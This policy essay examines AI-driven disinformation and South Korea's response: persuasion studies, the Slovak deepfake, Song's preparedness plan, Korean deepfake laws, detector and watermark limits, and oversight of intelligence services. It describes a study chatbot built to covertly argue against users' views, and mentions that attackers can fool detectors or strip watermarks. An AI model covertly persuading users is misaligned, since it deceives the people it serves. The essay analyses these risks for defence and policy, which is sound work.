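Participants in these studies agreed to sit through a conversation with someone trying to persuade them, but a covert operation has to work on people who have not agreed to this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to a covert operation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

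Researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

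The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. This seems right for chatbots, though the experiment covered one economic policy, which people may feel less strongly about than a war or a candidate. The persuader also controlled the chatbot in the experiment, whereas a foreign state would first have to get people to use its chatbot or influence one they already use.

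A shift of 1 point could still matter in a close race like South Korea's 2022 presidential election, which Yoon won by 0.73 points. But an operation would need to reach most of the electorate to move the national result by that much, and a view on an economic policy is easier to change than a vote.

### The sceptics and the Slovak deepfake

Before these experiments, sceptics had a strong argument from recent elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argued that generative AI had not disrupted the 2024 elections around the world, despite many commentators' expectations, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. An essay on the news site GovTech argued that this was because people usually change their beliefs only slightly when they encounter new information, and rarely change their behaviour.

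The case that worried people most was a fake audio clip that appeared in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both denied it, but the clip spread during a legally required silence period, when the media could not discuss the election. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine. Some newspapers asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

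De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) think this explanation is too simple in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Polls probably underestimated support for Fico because his distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Websites and social media accounts had been spreading pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010, and many Slovaks already felt close to Russia. Only 18 per cent trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation, so the clip fit what many people already suspected.

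But they don't dismiss the danger. The clip seems to have circulated widely on Telegram, where audiences are hard to measure, and prominent politicians shared it. Nobody can say exactly how many votes it changed.

Newer experiments weaken the sceptics' assumption that AI persuades no better than ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But Simon now argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving. Tadepalli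 (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that AI's success in studies had carried over to real politics, though a well-hidden operation would leave little evidence.

### Could the damage build up slowly?

Song could reasonably reply that the argument is about trust in government, which an operation could damage over many years without changing any single election. The Slovak case offers some support, because the clip appeared after more than a decade of disinformation, when the public believed almost nothing its government said. Deepfakes could also do harm without fooling anyone, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as false.

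None of the persuasion experiments above tests this reply directly, because they measured opinions, beliefs and donations, not trust in government. The Naver study measured likes and dislikes. In the experiments, the effect of one conversation mostly disappeared within months, so lasting damage would probably need repeated exposure. The eight-week study tested repeated exposure and found very little effect, but eight weeks is short compared with the decade or more that Slovakia experienced.

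Slovakia also shows why it is hard to blame foreign disinformation for a loss of trust. De Nadal and Jančárik attribute the low trust there to foreign and domestic operations and to chaotic government, including the collapse of the ruling coalition in December 2022. People had good reasons to distrust such a government even without Russian disinformation. Public confidence has risen since the election, so the decline was not a steady slide towards a failing state.

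Researchers could test Song's reply by following the same people for several years, recording what disinformation they see and checking whether their trust falls faster than that of similar people who see less. If heavy exposure made no difference, that would count against the reply. A clear effect on trust would establish only the first step of Song's sequence. The later steps, in which distrust leads to revolt and revolt disables the state, would need separate evidence.

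## What does Song propose, and how does it compare with what Korea has done?

Song wants South Korea to prepare for disinformation much as it prepares for a military attack, by watching for it, rehearsing the response and deciding in advance what the government will say. Korea has mostly responded by passing laws against false material and the people who spread it, though in July 2026 it held an exercise close to what Song had proposed. Song's plan would probably help against a crude foreign forgery. Its main weakness is that it has no safeguard against misuse by the military and intelligence services, which have secretly manipulated Korean opinion before.

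### Monitoring, manuals and messages

Song sets out the proposals in one paragraph at the end of a 2024 essay. Song argues that Korea should treat influence operations and state-backed disinformation as a security threat in cyberspace, and that this is more urgent than preparing for brain weapons. The first step Song proposes is to improve Korea's ability to monitor and understand activity in its own cyberspace.

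Song doesn't say which agency would do this or what data it could look at. Software needs only public posts to spot thousands of accounts posting identical text, but finding out who runs those accounts may require login records or private messages, which is much more intrusive.

Song also wants ministries and private organisations to rehearse national crises. Officials would imagine the false stories an attacker might spread about military security, politics, society or the environment, then write manuals for answering them. Song expects this to improve the response when a similar story appears. That seems right for tasks that change little between crises, such as finding someone overnight who can confirm a fact. A manual will help less with a story that nobody predicted, and Song cites no case in which an exercise improved a real response.

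The government would also need a strategic communication system covering all ministries and a platform for them to share information. Song thinks these would help officials judge the evidence together and decide quickly. According to FNF, Song said in the 2025 lecture that Korea had excellent digital infrastructure but critical gaps in cybersecurity resources, organisation and coordination between sectors.

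Companies would help with the monitoring, and the government would quickly pass what it learned to civil society. Song also wants to strengthen the public's outlook on security, but doesn't explain how. A government campaign to correct citizens' views on security could easily look partisan, especially before an election.

Finally, Song proposes closer intelligence cooperation with allies and friendly countries, as well as cooperation on brain research and strategic communication in the Indo-Pacific. The brain research seems the least useful of these proposals, because brainwave attacks are still speculative.

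Song takes no position on deepfake detectors or on what platforms should have to remove, either in the essay or in a later policy brief for CSDS on cooperation with Europe (Song, 2025). The brief is mostly about hacking.

### A fake crisis before a vote

Suppose a video spreads four days before a presidential election. In it, a South Korean general appears to announce that North Korean shells have hit a border island and that the army is calling up reservists. Song gives no worked example, but the proposals suggest how the government would respond.

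Analysts would notice hundreds of accounts posting the same clip within minutes and put it on the shared platform, where the defence ministry, the police, the intelligence service and the election commission could all see it. The military knows whether any shells have landed, so it could say whether the attack was real without testing the video. The manual would name the officer who confirms the facts and the person who announces them. Every ministry would then give the same account, preferably with evidence that journalists could check, such as live pictures from the island. Online platforms would receive a copy of the clip so they could find re-uploads, and American forces in Korea could confirm that they had seen no attack.

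This would probably work fairly well. Zelensky's quick denial helped defeat the fake surrender video in 2022, and a government that has rehearsed can deny a forgery faster.

Suppose instead that the clip is a "leaked" recording in which the defence minister seems to plan a border clash to help the ruling party's candidate. Only the people supposedly in the room know whether the conversation took place. The government has an obvious interest in denying it, so voters have good reason to doubt the denial. Ushiwaka criticises Japan for concentrating on checking facts after a falsehood has spread, and stresses the sender's credibility. If credibility matters that much, a messaging system run by ministries would be least useful when the falsehood is about the government itself. The election commission or a group of news organisations might be more convincing, but Song gives neither a specific role.

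### What Korea's laws do

Korea's laws mainly regulate content and speakers, while Song's proposals aim to make the state better prepared. The best-known law, which took effect on 29 January 2024, bans campaigning with deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, according to Asia Business Daily's *False Information, an AI-Generated Tsunami Approaches*. Min (2026), in *Problem of combating fake news in a globalized world*, says recent revisions to election law set severe fines and prison terms for people who make or distribute political deepfakes during campaigns.

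The ban might not cover the fake shelling video. It applies to election campaigning, and the video mentions no candidate, so prosecutors would have to show that its maker wanted to influence the vote. But a complete ban seems to cover harmless uses, such as a candidate's own AI avatar. Choi Jin-eung of the National Assembly Research Service told Asia Business Daily that Korea should define the banned conduct clearly and limit it to specific categories, because strict rules could suppress political speech and reporting in the public interest.

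A newer law, which Koreans call the "fake news law", covers falsehoods of all kinds. This amendment to the Information and Communications Network Act took effect on 7 July 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's summary, *가짜뉴스법(정보통신망법 개정안) 전면 시행 조사* (2026). Courts can award up to five times the damage caused by a deliberate falsehood. Platforms must delete or block material immediately after a report, and companies such as Naver and Kakao make the first judgement about whether it is false. Platforms that break the rules risk fines based on their revenue.

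Quick removal would help against the shelling video. But a company that risks a large fine for leaving a false post up has good reason to delete doubtful ones too, and could easily remove a genuine leak. The threat of damages would do little in those four days, because a court case takes much longer and needs a defendant the court can find.

Deletion was already a large part of the government's work. Citing the election commission, 최성훈 (2026) reports in *정부, 지방선거 딥페이크 조작 대응 강화* that the 10,510 illegal deepfake items in the 2025 presidential election were requests to delete videos.

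The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 to take effect in January 2026, also requires AI companies to label certain AI-generated output. Labels help when the maker of a video is willing to follow the rules, but a foreign intelligence service can remove the label or use a model that doesn't add one.

In Min's view, Korea's laws are consistently strongest against people in Korea, whom the authorities can identify and prosecute, and weakest against people and companies abroad. Korean prosecutors would have great difficulty punishing a Korean American in Texas who posts falsehoods on Facebook, and American law might protect the posts. If North Korea ran thousands of anonymous accounts through servers in several countries, South Korea might identify the source and still have no practical way to punish anyone. Regulators can audit Naver fairly easily, but Google, Meta,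 X and Telegram often make content decisions outside Korea. Min adds that strict rules at home may simply push some campaigns abroad.

This is a good argument for Song's approach, because a government can prepare its own response without a foreign court's cooperation. Min would add media literacy, independent fact-checking and trustworthy journalism, which depend much less on security agencies.

How much of Korea's disinformation comes from abroad is disputed, however. In *Institutional and Societal Mechanisms against Disinformation*, Park Eunkyung compares Korea with Taiwan, which faces systematic, coordinated campaigns by the Chinese Communist Party. Park finds that Korea's disinformation comes mainly from domestic causes, including party polarisation and the media's weak finances. If Park is right, Song's plan addresses the smaller part of the problem, and the military is poorly suited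 to handle the rest.

### Korea begins to rehearse

Some of what Song proposed was already government policy. Korea published a national cybersecurity strategy in February 2024, seven months before Song's essay. According to *South Korea’s 2024 Cyber Strategy*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, the strategy's five tasks included coordination between industry and government and cooperation with other countries. The strategy also moved from a defensive to an offensive posture, on the grounds that stronger defences alone had limits.

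The closest match to Song's ideas came in July 2026, when Korea and the United States held their first tabletop exercise on wartime disinformation, in which officials talk through a crisis without deploying anyone. Teraz.sk's *Kórea a USA viedli cvičenia zamerané na boj s dezinformáciami* (2026) reports that the two militaries organised it at the headquarters of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff in Seoul.

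Sputnik's *韓美首次舉行認知戰兵棋推演* (2026) gives more detail, based on a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the details are undramatic and match the Slovak report. The Joint Chiefs led the exercise. The ministries of defence, foreign affairs, culture and science took part, as did the media regulator, the National Intelligence Service and the police. Each agency explained how it would communicate with the public in an emergency, and they worked out a joint response.

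The exercise covers much of what Song had in mind, including the scenario, the range of ministries and the involvement of an ally. But Sputnik does not name the election commission, any technology company or any civic group among the participants. The commission would be essential in the days before a vote, and the companies control the platforms on which a fake would spread. The exercise also dealt with wartime, when putting the military in charge is easier to justify than during an election campaign.

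### The limits of detectors

The government's other new tool is a deepfake detector, which the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service built for the June 2026 local elections. It examines the overall flow of a video and looks for traces of editing in particular areas, such as faces. Ahn reports that, according to the ministry, the detector was about 92 per cent accurate in testing.

That accuracy is less impressive if most videos are real. Suppose officials check 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and the model correctly classifies 92 per cent of each kind. It would catch 92 fakes but also flag 792 real videos, so only about one in ten flagged videos would be fake. This would still leave human experts with fewer videos to examine, but it would be a terrible basis for automatic deletion.

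Detectors also performed 10 to 20 per cent worse on data unlike their training data in a review by Irish researchers of 50 detection methods on 10 datasets. 박 (2026) describes the review in *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'* (roughly, "even deepfake-detecting AI has structural limits"). Attackers who knew exactly how an undefended detector worked could fool it between 81 and 96 per cent of the time. A government can keep its model secret, so these attack rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

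Deepfake detectors can also be unreliable on Korean speech. Han Jong-gi, a professor at Sejong University in Seoul, told 박 that accuracy on Korean speech with background noise was only 35 to 53 per cent in one test. A method that relied on speech recognition trained only in English wrongly labelled 93 per cent of genuine voices as fake. Han's remedy is to train detectors on a collection of Korean voice deepfakes.

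Watermarks, which are hidden marks that AI companies add to their output, avoid some of these problems but create others. Google's SynthID can identify only material from models that support it, and some cropping and compression can remove the mark. C2PA, a standard for recording a file's origin and edits, doesn't establish whether the events the file shows happened. Screen capture can also remove the record, so a missing record doesn't show whether a file is genuine.

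A politician caught on tape could even add a watermark to the genuine recording to make it look fake. Researchers trained a voice detector on data in which only the synthetic voices had watermarks, and it learned to detect the watermark instead of signs of fakery. In a controlled test, this raised its equal error rate from 16 to 75 per cent. At that rate, a detector mistakes real voices for fake ones as often as it mistakes fakes for real ones. A commercial detection service also judged voices fake when the researchers added watermarks to them.

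Detectors don't show who made a fake, either, so investigators still need account records and original files to find a culprit. The police are spending 9.1 billion won between 2025 and 2027 on technology that compares video, sound and text, for example to check whether a speaker's lips match the voice. They also have 52 AI analysts in regional forces. For the shelling video, asking the military what happened, as Song suggests, would be quicker and more reliable than any of these tools.

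### The 2012 election and the case for oversight

Song's essay presents peacetime influence operations as a joint matter for the armed forces and intelligence services. The 2025 brief goes further, saying that cooperation with Europe would work best through direct collaboration between military and intelligence communities.

Korea has tried giving these services a role in online opinion, with bad results. Intelligence and Cyber Command staff covertly posted comments around the 2012 presidential election, which led to convictions at the Supreme Court. A service that monitors public opinion for foreign manipulation has the information it would need to manipulate opinion itself. Song does not mention the scandal in either the essay or the brief.

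In the 2024 paper, Shin of the Asan Institute also blames the scandal for Korea's slow preparation against foreign influence, compared with the United States and the European Union. According to the institute's summary of the paper, even discussing the subject became taboo after the convictions. If Shin is right, leaving the services out entirely would have a drawback, because they can detect foreign activity that a newspaper or an election official cannot.

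Shin proposes regulating the services by law. *Recommendations on Cybersecurity Law and Strategy for the Lee Jae-myung Administration* (Shin, 2025) describes almost 20 years of failed attempts to pass a basic law on cybersecurity. The bills failed largely because ministries and agencies fought over who would be in charge, and the public also distrusted them. Shin wants Korea to give up its "obsession" with such a law. Song also complains that Korea has no comprehensive law, but says its absence can't justify a passive approach.

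Song and Shin disagree more about what should come first. In the longer Korean version, Shin accepts that governments now have to collect intelligence online, but warns that doing so abroad can infringe other countries' sovereignty and people's rights. A legal basis would define what staff may do, let supervisors keep collection within necessary limits, and protect staff in disputes with other states. Song calls for more monitoring but doesn't set any of these conditions.

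The case for limits is even stronger inside Korea, where the same agencies would be watching their own voters. Song could reply that they would look only for foreign accounts, but they would have to examine accounts to learn which ones are foreign. The Naver study collected comments from millions of ordinary users to find its suspects. Its tool also lists the reasons for flagging them, as 김 reports, so an outside reviewer could check those reasons. The reviewer would still need the power to stop an agency from acting on a weak case.

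Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, treat AI-based defences as themselves a risk to rights. A model like the one in the Naver study could mistake a citizen's comments for a foreigner's. The error does little damage if an agency only counts the flagged comments, but if the agency deletes them or opens a file on the writer, it has punished lawful speech.

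Korea could reduce these risks without giving up Song's plan. A law could ban the services from posting covertly to Koreans, put the election commission in charge during campaigns and require the services to report what they monitor to the National Assembly. These rules would not slow the response to the shelling video, because the military would only have to say whether an attack happened.

### Working with allies

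Song's 2025 brief gives the most detail on working with allies. Korea and the European Union agreed a Security and Defence Partnership in November 2024 that covers 15 areas, including strategic communication and foreign information manipulation. Song wants to build on it with a regular "Euro-Pacific" cyber defence exercise for governments and companies, and with tabletop exercises on disinformation. Song also proposes a Euro-Pacific Information Fusion Centre, where the two sides would share intelligence on cyber threats, warn each other early and coordinate their responses. For example, if the accounts behind the shelling video had spread fake content about a border crisis in Poland a month earlier, the centre might help Korea recognise them within hours.

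The brief also recommends putting practical cooperation ahead of publicly "naming and shaming" attackers, which is more doubtful advice. It makes sense for hacking, because defenders can quietly share details of malware and fix their systems. But an influence operation targets the public, and telling people who is behind a story may be the best defence. Korea's 2023 report on China's fake news sites did this, and the Asan Institute's summary praises it as an example of cooperation between the state and technology companies.

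Song attributes Korea's hesitation to diplomatic caution towards major regional powers. Three joint warnings that Korea issued with Britain, Germany and the United States between November 2023 and July 2024 fit this explanation, since all were about North Korean hacking. Naming China would have more serious consequences for Korea, which may be why quiet cooperation appeals to Song.

The United States is a less certain partner than it was. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation and propaganda, closed after Congress declined to extend it in 2024. Republican critics said it violated free speech, according to 洪. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, which also makes the help Song hopes for from companies less likely. American researchers are still working on the problem. The Stimson Center, for example, has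 a project on how the United States and its allies could cooperate against it, *Countering AI Disinformation and Implications for the US-ROK Alliance*.

The July 2026 exercise shows that the American military is still willing to work with Korea on this, but military cooperation is better suited to dealing with a fake attack than a fake scandal about a candidate. Japan may become a more useful intelligence partner, since it passed a law in May 2026 creating a National Intelligence Council and a new intelligence bureau. Ushiwaka considers this a step forward. Sharing more intelligence with Japan or Europe would also give Korea's services more material on what people say online, so the limits Shin wants would have to cover information from allies too.
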